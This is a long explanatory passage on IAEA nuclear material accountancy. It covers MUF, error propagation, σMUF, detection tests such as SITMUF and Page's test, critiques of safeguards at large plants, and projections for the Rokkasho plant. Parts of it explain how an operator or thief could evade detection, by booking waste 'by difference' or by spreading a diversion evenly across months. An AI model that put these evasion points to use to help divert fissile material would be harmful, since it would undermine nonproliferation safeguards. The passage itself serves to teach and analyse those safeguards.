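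MUF can be negative even when material has been stolen. If the plant had recovered 5 kg of forgotten hold-up and a thief had taken 2 kg, MUF would also be −3 kg. An unexplained gain shows that at least one of the four terms is wrong, and operators should investigate it as they would an unexplained loss.

### Outputs calculated by difference

MUF can reveal a loss only if the operator determines each of the four terms independently. Operators are most tempted to break this rule with waste, because it is bulky, varied and expensive to measure. An operator might measure everything else and assume that the remainder went into the waste.

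Let P be the plutonium shipped as product and W the plutonium in waste, so that Y = P + W. An operator who calculates the waste "by difference" sets

W = PB + X − P − PE

Putting this into the MUF equation gives

MUF = PB + X − P − (PB + X − P − PE) − PE = 0

The result is zero whatever the inventory team finds. In the imaginary plant, W would be 100 + 800 − 776 − 117 = 7 kg, although the drums contain only 4 kg, so the missing 3 kg would be recorded as waste. If a thief took another 50 kg, the physical inventory would fall to 67 kg, the waste figure would rise to 57 kg and MUF would still be zero.

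The same thing happens if the operator uses the gap in the balance as the estimate of hold-up. The IAEA accepts estimates only if they are based on measurements. An estimate of hold-up from radiation readings along a pipe can be too high or too low, and some of that error will appear in MUF. An estimate taken from the balance always makes MUF zero, so it provides no check.

### What the state sends to Vienna

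The operator prepares the figures for each material balance area, and the state passes them to the IAEA's headquarters. The standard agreement provides for these reports:

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material covered by the agreement | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Receipts, shipments, discards and other changes, batch by batch | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or was established |
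| Material balance report | The balance from the beginning inventory to MUF, with a list of every batch in stock | 30 days after the physical inventory taking |
| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or an unexpected change in containment that would allow unauthorised removal | Without delay |

States can attach notes to explain an entry and can correct their figures later, for example when a laboratory finishes its analysis. They must keep the underlying records for at least five years. Twice a year the IAEA sends each state the book inventory it has calculated from the change reports, which helps both sides find missing or incorrect entries.

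Routine reports alone would be too slow to meet the one-month timeliness goal that applied to unirradiated plutonium. A state need not report a shipment made on 1 March until 30 April, and an unnoticed loss may not show up until the next annual stocktaking. Inspectors therefore also check the stock between stocktakings, comparing it with the book inventory before the operator has closed a balance.

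## Measurement error and the uncertainty of the balance

The imaginary fuel plant ended the year with 3 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Whether measurement error alone could explain the gap depends on how accurately the plant measured the 800 kg that came in, the 780 kg that went out, and the stock at the start and end of the year.

### Weighing, sampling and analysis

The IAEA's manual on safeguards statistics (1982) divides the measurement of nuclear material into three operations, each with its own errors: weighing the material or measuring its volume, taking a sample, and analysing the sample.

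Weighing is usually the most accurate step, and liquids are harder to measure. The operator uses pressure readings to find the depth and density of the solution in a tank, then converts the depth into a volume with an earlier calibration of that tank.

For plutonium oxide, the IAEA recommends taking two one-gram samples to represent a can holding kilograms. Pure oxide is uniform enough that sampling adds an error of only about 0.1%. For dirty scrap from the manufacture of mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, the error is 10%, because one sample may contain much more plutonium than the next, and accurate laboratory analysis cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample.

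Laboratories usually find the concentration by destructive analysis, which uses up the sample or changes its physical form. In titration, a chemist adds a reagent of known strength until a reaction is complete, and works out the amount of plutonium from the amount used. In isotope dilution, the chemist thoroughly mixes in a known amount of an isotope that the sample hardly contains, such as plutonium-244. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, then measures the ratio between the isotopes. If the chemist added 1 milligram of plutonium-244 and the instrument finds five atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-244, the sample contained about 4.9 milligrams of plutonium-239. Spilling some of the mixture would not affect the result, because the ratio would stay the same.

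### Measuring without opening the container

Operators and inspectors cannot take a representative sample from a finished fuel assembly or a drum of mixed waste, so they use non-destructive assay, which measures the radiation or heat the material emits.

Each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a gamma detector can show which isotopes are present and in what proportions. But dense material absorbs many of the rays before they escape, which makes the total amount in a large item difficult to measure this way.

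Neutrons escape from dense nuclear material more easily than gamma rays do. Some plutonium nuclei, mainly those of plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. A coincidence counter detects neutrons that arrive almost together, which distinguishes them from background neutrons that arrive singly. The operator uses the proportions of the isotopes to convert the count into total plutonium. Moisture in the powder can distort the result because hydrogen slows neutrons down. Uranium emits too few neutrons for this method, so instruments for measuring it contain a neutron source that makes some of the uranium split.

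A calorimeter measures the heat from radioactive decay. A kilogram of plutonium-239 gives off about 2 watts, but plutonium-238 produces nearly 300 times as much per kilogram, so this method also depends on a good measurement of the proportion of each isotope.

### What accuracy to expect

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the accuracy that a typical plant laboratory or inspection team should achieve under normal conditions. The agency estimates measurement errors from the differences between operators' and inspectors' results for the same items, and outside experts review the estimates. The values are aims rather than legal limits, and evaluators compare a plant's performance against them. The IAEA used to revise them about every ten years, but *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues,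 2024) describes a new process that allows updates at any time.

The table shows some values as relative standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an item up to 20 kg, electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Volume in a main accounting tank, new large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
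| Volume in a main accounting tank, older plant | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| Plutonium concentration in oxide, titration | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| Plutonium concentration in highly radioactive samples, isotope dilution | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.28% |
| Plutonium in a can of oxide, neutron counting | 1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, neutron counting | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |

Independent errors partly offset one another, so the combined error is less than their sum. To calculate it, an accountant squares each error, adds the squares and takes the square root. The accountant combines errors from different operations in the same way.

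If a tank in an older reprocessing plant holds 10 kg of plutonium in dissolved fuel, the errors in volume, concentration and sampling combine to 0.58%, or 58 grams. Sampling contributes 0.3% random and 0.2% systematic error. Replacing the tank with one that meets the standard for new plants would reduce the combined error only to 47 grams, because the sampling and analysis errors would remain.

For a can of oxide, weighing, sampling and titration together give a random error of about 0.18% and a systematic error of about 0.15%. Neutron counting is quicker and doesn't require opening the can, but its combined random and systematic error is nearly five times as large.

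### Random and systematic error

During the 2010 revision of the target values, some specialists questioned why the list separated random from systematic error, since laboratories normally report one total uncertainty for each result. According to the IAEA, safeguards evaluators replied that they need the distinction when they add up many measurements, as they must to close a material balance.

Random error changes from one measurement to the next, making some results too high and others too low, so the errors tend to cancel in a long series. Systematic error stays the same throughout the series. Some reprocessing plants, for example, use a stream of air to lift samples out of a tank. Some of the liquid evaporates on the way, which makes the sample more concentrated than the solution in the tank. The laboratory could analyse a hundred such samples, get almost identical results, and still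 overstate the plutonium every time.

Croft and Burr (2021) point out that a random error can become a systematic one in *Essential Statistical Concepts*, a primer from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Calibrating an instrument requires a reference item of known content. If a laboratory makes a small random error when it measures that item, the error becomes systematic for every measurement that relies on the calibration.

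The standard error model covers both kinds. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a software package from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, writes it in this form:

observed value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the relative random error and s is the relative systematic error. Both have a mean of zero, and their standard deviations are δr and δs. Each new measurement has a new value of r, while s stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument.

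Now suppose that a plant measures n batches, each containing m kilograms of plutonium, with the same calibration. The error in the total is

m × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + n × m × s

The random errors are independent, so their variances add. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The systematic error is the same in every batch, so the errors themselves add up before anyone squares them:

variance of the total = n × m² × δr² + (n × m)² × δs²

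The part of the standard deviation that comes from random error grows with the square root of the number of batches, while the part from systematic error grows in proportion to the number of batches. With 100 batches, the random part is 10 times as large as for one batch, and the systematic part is 100 times as large.

### The variance of MUF

MUF is PB + X − Y − PE, the beginning inventory plus increases, minus decreases and the ending inventory. If the errors in these four terms are independent, the variance of MUF is the sum of their variances:

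σMUF² = var(PB) + var(X) + var(Y) + var(PE)

All the signs are positive because errors in the amounts subtracted add just as much uncertainty as errors in the amounts added.

The imaginary plant received its 800 kg of plutonium in 400 cans. Suppose it measures them four at a time, as 100 batches of 8 kg, with a random error of 0.5% and a systematic error of 0.2%. For simplicity, treat the 780 kg of output as 390 cans of 2 kg, measured with a random error of 0.2% and a systematic error of 0.15%, close to the target values for oxide. The plant knows each of its two inventories to 1%, with independent errors.

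| Source of error | Calculation | Standard deviation (kg) | Variance (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, random | 0.5% × 8 × √100 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Inputs, systematic | 0.2% × 800 | 1.60 | 2.560 |
| Outputs, random | 0.2% × 2 × √390 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Outputs, systematic | 0.15% × 780 | 1.17 | 1.369 |
| Beginning inventory | 1% × 100 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Ending inventory | 1% × 117 | 1.17 | 1.369 |
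| σMUF | Square root of total variance | 2.54 | 6.464 |

The plant's σMUF is therefore about 2.5 kg. The 3 kg gap is about 1.2 times as large, so measurement error could easily have produced it, although the calculation cannot rule out a theft.

Systematic error makes up 96% of the variance in the flows, even though the random error of a single measurement is larger than its systematic error. Treating all the errors in the flows as random would give a combined standard deviation of about 0.4 kg instead of the correct 2.0 kg.

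The calculation assumes that the terms have no errors in common. If the plant weighed both inputs and outputs on a scale that read 0.2% too high, the two errors would mostly cancel. The balance would be wrong by only 0.2% of the 20 kg difference between inputs and outputs, or 40 grams. Little of the error cancels this way in a reprocessing plant, because the plant measures incoming plutonium as a solution in a tank and outgoing plutonium as powder in cans.

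Errors in the inventories can cancel too. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, from Sandia National Laboratories, includes a correction for a systematic error that affects both stocktakings. In the notation used here, the correction is −2 × PB × PE × δs². If the whole 1% error in the example were of this kind, the inventories would contribute only 0.17 kg to the uncertainty, and σMUF would fall to about 2.0 kg. But the error in estimating the material stuck in pipes may differ from year to year, so the plant cannot rely on this cancellation.

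σMUF makes no allowance for mistakes in the books or the count. If the plant had forgotten a drum containing 10 kg, σMUF would hardly change, but MUF would be about four standard deviations higher.

### Why more measurements help so little

Repeating every measurement would reduce σMUF only slightly in the example plant, because the systematic errors would be the same each time. Measuring each batch four times would halve the random error, but even if repetition eliminated random error in the flows entirely, σMUF would fall only from 2.54 kg to 2.51 kg.

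To reduce those errors, the plant has to check its instruments independently, either by measuring certified reference materials, whose contents another laboratory has established, or by analysing some samples with a second method. If the check shows that an instrument reads too high, staff can correct the results. But the reference material's stated contents are also uncertain, so some systematic error remains after the correction.

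Frequent recalibration also helps, provided that each calibration introduces a new and independent error. If the example plant recalibrated all its instruments every three months and processed equal amounts in between, the systematic error in its flows would fall by half, and σMUF would be about 1.9 kg. The improvement would be smaller if staff used the same inaccurate reference item every time. Recalibrating the laboratory instruments also would not correct errors caused by evaporation during sampling.

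### Expected error by type of plant

In the 1970s the IAEA used operating experience to estimate how accurately each type of bulk plant could close its balance. It still compares a plant's σMUF with these estimates, which it lists as relative standard deviations. The last column gives the equivalent uncertainty for a balance of 1,000 kg.

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty | On 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
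| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 2 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 3 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 5 kg |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 8 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 10 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 40 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 250 kg |

The differences mostly reflect the form of the material. An enrichment plant handles one pure compound in cylinders that staff can weigh and sample accurately. A reprocessing plant starts with a highly radioactive solution, and a waste store may contain gloves, filters and sludge with very uneven amounts of plutonium.

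An error of 25% is tolerable only when there is little plutonium in the waste. The example plant discards 4 kg a year, and the calculation above used the same accuracy for this plutonium as for clean powder. If the plant knew this amount only to within 25%, or 1 kg, σMUF would rise from 2.5 kg to about 2.7 kg. The waste, which is half a percent of the output, would then contribute almost as much uncertainty as the rest of the output.

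Without that complication, the example plant's σMUF is 0.3% of its throughput. This is better than the 0.5% that the IAEA expects of plutonium fuel fabrication, or 4 kg for a plant of this size. The IAEA has never revised its figures, which date from the 1970s, so a modern plant that only just meets them could probably do better.

### The problem of scale

The uncertainty of a plant's balance can fall as a percentage of throughput even as the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium becomes harder to detect. Suppose the example plant's throughput grows tenfold, to 1,000 batches in and 3,900 cans out each year, while its inventories and the quality of its measurements stay the same. The random error in the flows rises from 0.4 kg to 1.3 kg, the systematic error rises from 2.0 kg to 19.8 kg, and σMUF reaches about 20 kg. σMUF has fallen from 0.32% to 0.25% of throughput, but it has risen from less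 than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg to two and a half times that quantity.

Reprocessing plants have the same problem on a larger scale. A plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, 1% of it plutonium, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium. At the expected uncertainty of 1%, its σMUF is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The current target values suggest that a new plant could do better. Its systematic error would be about 0.3% for the solution coming in and 0.15% for the oxide going out. If these errors stayed the same all year, they would amount to 24 kg and 12 kg, or about 27 kg combined. That is a third of the older figure but more than three significant quantities, and it excludes the inventories and the waste.

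Closing the balance every month reduces the amount of material each balance covers, which helps inspectors notice a sudden loss, but it does not reduce the error for the whole year. Sandia National Laboratories explains that when a loss is spread across the full period, monthly balances have no advantage over a single balance for that period.

To bring σMUF back down to 2.5 kg, the large reprocessing plant would have to close its yearly balance to within about 0.03%. That is the target value for the uncertainty in weighing a single can on an electronic balance, and sampling the powder and measuring its plutonium content add further uncertainty.

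## Deciding whether material is missing

The imaginary fuel plant has 3 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, and its σMUF (σ for short) is about 2.54 kg. To decide whether the gap justifies an alarm, accountants use a hypothesis test, which limits how often chance alone can trigger an alarm.

### False alarms and missed losses

The test starts by assuming that nothing is missing, in which case the measured MUF varies around zero. A balance combines hundreds of measurements, and the sum of many errors tends to follow a bell curve. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, therefore treats MUF as following one. If someone has removed M kilograms, the curve keeps its width but its centre moves from zero to M.

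The inspector raises an alarm if MUF is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more real losses undetected. Inspectors usually choose an acceptable false alarm probability, which fixes the threshold at z × σ. For a probability of 5%, z is 1.645, because 5% of values on a bell curve lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The example plant's threshold is 1.645 × 2.54 = 4.18 kg, so its MUF of 3 kg raises no alarm.

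After a real loss, MUF equals M plus the measurement error, so it exceeds the threshold whenever the error exceeds zσ − M. This gives the probability of detecting the loss:

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. For a loss of 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, M/σ is 3.15, so the detection probability is Φ(1.505), or about 93%.

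Reducing false alarms also reduces the chance of detecting a theft:

| False alarm probability | z | Threshold | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.3 kg | 97% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.2 kg | 93% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 5.9 kg | 79% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 7.8 kg | 52% |

With a 5% false alarm probability, an inspectorate that reviews 100 balances a year should expect five false alarms even if nobody has stolen anything. Each one may mean searching the records, measuring containers again or stopping production to clean out the equipment. Burr and colleagues describe thresholds of two to three standard deviations, which give false alarm probabilities of about 2.3% to 0.1%.

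The absence of an alarm does not show that all the plutonium is there. A plant with the same σ and no missing plutonium would have a gap of 3 kg or more about one year in eight. But if a thief had taken exactly 3 kg, the test would have missed it about two times in three. With 95% confidence, the measured gap rules out only losses above about 7.2 kg (3 + 4.18).

An inspector can also compare the two explanations directly. Sandia National Laboratories suggests dividing the height of one bell curve at the measured value by the height of the other. For the example plant, a MUF of 3 kg is about 3.5 times as likely if nothing is missing as after a loss of 8 kg. To turn this ratio into the odds of a theft, the inspector also needs to know how likely a theft was before the measurement, and there is no reliable figure for that.

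### The 3.3σ rule

Safeguards planners commonly aim for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with a false alarm probability of 5%. Φ(x) equals 0.95 when x is 1.645, so the loss has to satisfy

M/σ − 1.645 = 1.645

M = 3.29σ, or roughly 3.3σ

Half of this distance limits false alarms to 5%, and the other half limits missed losses to 5%. If the inspector also wants an alarm when too much material turns up, the 5% false-alarm rate has to cover errors in both directions. The threshold then rises to 1.96σ and the detectable loss to about 3.6σ.

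For 8 kg of plutonium, the rule requires a σ of no more than about 2.4 kg. The example plant just misses this. The table compares it with the two estimates given earlier for a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year:

| Plant | σ | Threshold at 5% false alarms | Loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example fuel plant | 2.54 kg | 4.2 kg | 8.4 kg | 93% |
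| Large reprocessing plant, current target values | 27 kg | 44 kg | 89 kg | 9% |
| Large reprocessing plant, 1970s estimate | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg | 6% |

A detection probability of 6% is very poor, because the test raises an alarm 5% of the time even when nothing is missing. An inspector who ignored the measurements and raised an alarm at random in one year out of twenty would detect a loss almost as often.

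The rule also assumes that the inspector knows σ, when in practice σ is only an estimate from past measurements. Burr and colleagues calculated how this affects a related test, in which the IAEA compares its own measurements of individual items with the operator's. They assumed ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections, and random and systematic errors of equal size. With a threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations, there was only a 38% chance that the actual false alarm probability was 5% or less. To be 99% sure of keeping it to 5% or less, the inspector would need a threshold of 2.94, and would then miss more real losses.

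### One yearly balance or twelve monthly ones

When a plant closes its balance more often, each test needs a higher threshold to keep the yearly false alarm probability the same, which limits how much the extra tests help to detect small losses. Suppose a plant closes its balance every month with a σ of 1 kg, and the errors in different months are independent. If the inspector tested every month at a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To keep the yearly figure at 5%, each monthly test can have a false alarm probability of only 0.43%, which raises the monthly threshold to 2.63 kg.

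Alternatively, the inspector can add up the twelve MUFs and test the total once. The sum has a σ of √12 ≈ 3.46 kg, and the threshold is 5.7 kg. The table shows how the two methods perform when a thief takes 6 kg during the year. The last column gives the best result any test could achieve if the inspector knew the pattern of the theft in advance.

| How the thief takes 6 kg | Yearly sum | Twelve monthly tests | Best test for a known pattern |
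|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg in one month | 53% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 kg in each of two months | 53% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 2 kg in each of three months | 53% | 62% | 97% |
| 1.5 kg in each of four months | 53% | 44% | 91% |
| 0.5 kg in every month | 53% | 18% | 53% |

Monthly tests are much better at detecting an abrupt diversion. But if a thief takes 0.5 kg a month, each removal is well within the month's measurement error, and the tests usually miss all twelve removals.

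Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), found that the best test for a loss of a given size over a fixed period uses only the sum of the intermediate balances, if the inspector does not know how the loss is spread over that period. Taking a weighted average of the monthly figures, or testing each month and then combining the results, gives a lower probability of detection.

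The last column of the table helps to explain why. With independent balances and a σ of 1 kg, the best test for a known pattern gives more weight to the months in which the thief takes more. If m₁ to m₁₂ are the monthly losses in kilograms, its detection probability is

Φ(√(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₂²) − z)

For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all the losses are equal. For twelve losses of 0.5 kg, the square root of that sum is 1.73, which gives a detection probability of 53%. Testing the yearly sum already achieves 53%, so no other test can do better against equal losses, the pattern that is hardest to detect. A thief who understands the statistics would choose this pattern, and any test that does better against other patterns does worse against it.

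In a real plant, the uncertainty differs from month to month and the errors are correlated. Shoman explains that the hardest loss to detect is then one spread unevenly over time, with more material taken in periods whose errors contribute more to the uncertainty of the total.

The result also applies to dividing a plant into smaller material balance areas. A separate account for one workshop makes it easier to detect a loss there. But if someone takes a little from every workshop, the account for the whole plant is the better test. Subdividing still helps show where and when a loss happened.

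Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors. According to Sandia, Burr and Hamada later showed that including systematic errors does not change the conclusion.

### Cumulative MUF

The sum used in the yearly test is the cumulative MUF. Adding balances together cancels the inventories taken between them, because each month's ending inventory is also the next month's beginning inventory. For two months:

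(PB + X₁ − Y₁ − P₁) + (P₁ + X₂ − Y₂ − PE) = PB + X₁ + X₂ − Y₁ − Y₂ − PE

P₁ is the inventory taken between the two months. If the team undercounts it by 1 kg, the first month shows a false loss of 1 kg and the second a false gain of 1 kg, but the sum of the two months is correct.

An inspector can also check the running total each month instead of waiting until December. Shoman notes that this is good at detecting protracted losses early in the sequence but worse at detecting later ones. If a thief takes 2 kg in each of the first three months in the example, the loss by the end of March is 3.5 times the σ of the running total. If he does the same from October to December, the loss is only 1.7 times σ, because the total also includes the errors from the nine earlier months.

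A running total over several years can reveal a loss that each yearly test misses. If the fuel plant had a MUF of 3 kg for three years in a row, the total would be 9 kg. If the errors were independent each year, the σ of the total would be 4.4 kg and the threshold 7.2 kg, so the total would trigger an alarm in the third year. But if the plant never recalibrated its instruments, the same systematic errors would recur every year. The σ would be more than 6 kg and the threshold more than 10 kg, so the 9 kg total would not trigger an alarm. Running totals are therefore much less useful if the plant cannot show that its systematic errors change from year to year.

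### The standardised independent sequence

Because neighbouring balances share an inventory, an apparent loss in one month makes an apparent gain in the next more likely. Statisticians remove this dependence by converting the MUFs into a new sequence, the standardised independently transformed MUF, or SITMUF. For each period, they predict MUF from the earlier ones, subtract the prediction from the measured value, and divide the result by its standard deviation:

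SITMUF = (MUF − MUF predicted from earlier periods) / standard deviation of the difference

Suppose the monthly MUF has a σ of 1 kg, and the inventory shared by neighbouring months gives their MUFs a correlation of −0.4. In January, MUF is +2 kg. If an undercounted inventory caused part of this, some of the missing material should reappear in February. The predicted MUF for February is −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 kg, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92 kg, around that prediction.

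If February's MUF is +1 kg, it passes the ordinary monthly test because it is only one standard deviation from zero. But it is 1.8 kg above the prediction, so SITMUF is 1.8/0.92, or about 1.96. A value this high would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time.

For a long sequence, the calculation needs a covariance matrix, which records how the errors in each pair of balances vary together. Pike and Woods developed the transformation, and Picard later showed that the Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix operation, makes it easy to compute. The decomposition factors the covariance matrix Σ into CCᵀ, where C is a triangular matrix. Multiplying the MUF sequence by the inverse of C gives SITMUF.

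One advantage is that the alarm threshold depends only on the number of balances, so planners can use the same threshold for different plants. The predictions also improve as balances accumulate, which makes a loss late in the year easier to detect. Burr and colleagues caution that ordinary MUF still detects some loss patterns better. An inspector who uses the wrong covariance matrix will also predict each MUF wrongly.

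### Page's test

Page's test, which dates from a 1954 paper on industrial inspection, is a running total that cannot fall below zero. Inspectors usually apply it to SITMUF:

Pᵢ = max(Pᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k, 0)

Here yᵢ is the new SITMUF value and k is an allowance subtracted each time. The test raises an alarm when P exceeds a threshold h. In this example k is 0.5 and h is 3.5:

| Month | SITMUF | P |
|---|---|---|
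| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.9 (alarm) |

No month's value comes close to the monthly threshold of 2.63, but six moderately high values in a row trigger an alarm. Resetting P to zero also prevents gains early in the year from hiding a later loss, as they could in cumulative MUF.

A common rule is to set k to half the loss per period that the inspector wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. A large k with a low h works well for abrupt losses, and a small k with a high h for protracted ones. Inspectors can run both versions side by side, with thresholds that keep the combined false alarm probability at 5% a year. Planners find these thresholds by simulating many years without losses.

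The test is popular because it performs reasonably well against many patterns of diversion, though it can't beat the yearly sum against the one that is hardest to detect. Statisticians outside nuclear accountancy call this kind of test CUSUM. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) notes that it minimises the worst-case average detection delay if the inspector knows exactly how the data behave before and after a diversion begins. However, nobody knows in advance how a diversion will change the data.

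Yılmaz and colleagues simulated an enrichment plant that secretly made 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% during about one shipment in five. They tried to detect this from the time between shipments and the plant's electricity consumption, rather than from material balances. Electricity consumption rose by about 1% during the diversions. CUSUM tests performed poorly on each series separately, but a version that analysed both together was the only method to detect the diversion with a reasonable delay. It first had to learn the plant's normal behaviour from 1,000 shipments known to be free of diversion, which inspectors might struggle to obtain at a real plant.

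### Near-real-time accountancy

In near-real-time accountancy, the operator closes the balance frequently while the plant is running rather than waiting for the annual stocktaking. The operator uses process monitoring, such as continuous tank readings, to estimate how much material is in the equipment instead of emptying it each time.

Burr and colleagues write that specialists generally accept frequent testing as valuable, even though it is slightly worse than a yearly test at detecting protracted losses. The trade-off makes sense because a state in a hurry could have a weapon before the next annual stocktaking, though a state that can take its time has less need to risk one large removal.

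Frequent data also help detect losses that span two accounting years. In the monthly example, suppose a thief takes 0.5 kg a month from July to the following June. Each yearly sum then includes only 3 kg of the loss, and the chance that at least one yearly test detects it is about 39%, compared with 53% if all the thefts fall in the same year. Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, argue that near-real-time accountancy suits tests that can raise an alarm after any new result, rather than only on a fixed date.

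Inspectors can also use process monitoring as a test in its own right, by comparing the measured level in a tank with the level a model of the plant predicts. They can then combine the differences with the material balances. Burr and colleagues found that this method is highly likely to detect abrupt losses, but detects slow ones well only along the diversion routes the planners have specified. International inspectors also lack an established way to confirm that the operator's monitoring data are genuine.

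All the tests above assume that the operator has not falsified the data. To allow for falsification, inspectors adjust MUF using the differences between their own measurements and the operator's. However, *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* found that the usual adjustment is no longer the best one over a sequence of balances.

### Miller's criticism and the replies

In 1990 the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, published *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* by Marvin Miller of MIT. Miller argued that the IAEA could not use accountancy to meet its detection goal at large plutonium plants. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls Miller's paper seminal and attributes the problem to both technical and political obstacles.

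Under the 3.3σ rule, a large reprocessing plant with a σ of 80 kg can reliably detect only losses of about 260 kg or more, which is over 30 significant quantities.

Defenders of the system can reasonably cite near-real-time accountancy for abrupt losses but, given Avenhaus and Jaech's result, not for protracted ones. Burr and colleagues, who include an IAEA specialist, accept that plants with a large throughput typically cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year with 95% probability, so Miller's argument holds on this point.

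The IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and inspectors' observations. A thief who removes 8 kg without the material balance revealing it still has to carry it out of the plant, so the detection probability of the whole system may be much higher than that of accountancy alone, though nobody can say by how much. Burr and Hamada note that accountancy is the only part of safeguards whose benefits specialists routinely quantify, and Burr and colleagues say that the detection probability of enhanced surveillance is hard to estimate. The other measures may well detect what accountancy misses, but that is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

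In the IAEA's statement for 2004, its advisory group on safeguards found the inspection criteria "basically sound" and gave priority to the wider use of integrated safeguards, which combine all the measures available in a state and can reduce routine inspections. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center replied that the IAEA should not expand integrated safeguards at the expense of better accountancy at declared plants. The advisory group's finding concerned the criteria as a whole and does not rebut Miller's calculation.

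### Rokkasho

The argument matters in practice for the reprocessing plant that Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited is building at Rokkasho, in northern Japan. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant will be able to process up to 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the capacity used in the calculations above. Japan has no nuclear weapons and has placed its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors will have to verify the plant's balances.

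The plant is still unfinished. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May that the company had postponed completion 27 times, most recently to the end of March 2027. The local governor said that it would "definitely be delayed" again, while the government's chief spokesman said that the deadline had not changed. According to JAIF, an industry association, the head of the electricity companies' federation was more optimistic and expected the company to finish explaining the design to the regulator after one more review meeting. In September, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reprinted by nuclear-news, still described Japan's reprocessing policy as lacking a clear path forward.

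The Japan Atomic Energy Commission expects the plant to recover no plutonium before April 2027, even if the company meets the deadline. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the company plans to reprocess 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028, increasing to 400 tonnes in the fiscal year that begins in April 2030.

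The table applies the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 1% to this schedule. The last row assumes that the fuel contains the same share of plutonium when the plant runs at full capacity.

| Stage | Plutonium | σ | Loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 to March 2028 | 600 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg | 38% |
| Year from April 2030 | 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 105 kg | 8% |
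| Full capacity, per year | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 211 kg | 6% |

If the plant met the current target values for its main measurements, σ for the year from April 2030 would be about 11 kg instead of 32 kg, not counting errors in the inventories and waste. With that σ, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would be about 18%.

The company also plans to begin making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel in the same fiscal year, using 2,000 kg of plutonium. At the 0.5% uncertainty that the IAEA expects of such plants, σ would be 10 kg, and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would be about 20%.

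Monthly balances would make an abrupt diversion much easier to detect. In the year from April 2030, the reprocessing plant would handle about 267 kg of plutonium a month. At 1% uncertainty, the monthly σ would be about 2.7 kg, again excluding the error in estimating what is inside the equipment. With the monthly threshold of 2.63σ, the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg in a single month would be about 64%, compared with 8% for the yearly balance. If someone took the same 8 kg evenly over the year, each month's loss would be about 0.7 kg, a quarter of the monthly σ.

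## Falsified records, insiders and the controls around the balance

MUF is the difference between a plant's own figures. If the stock list shows 2 kg of plutonium in a can that has been emptied, the list still agrees with the books, so MUF doesn't change. The operator writes both, so inspectors have to measure some of the material themselves. Plant managers have a similar problem with their staff, because an employee may be able to take material and change the record of it.

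### Hiding a loss from inspectors

Suppose a state wants to divert 8 kg from the imaginary fuel plant. The IAEA distinguishes two main ways of hiding the loss, which differ in what the operator does with the records.

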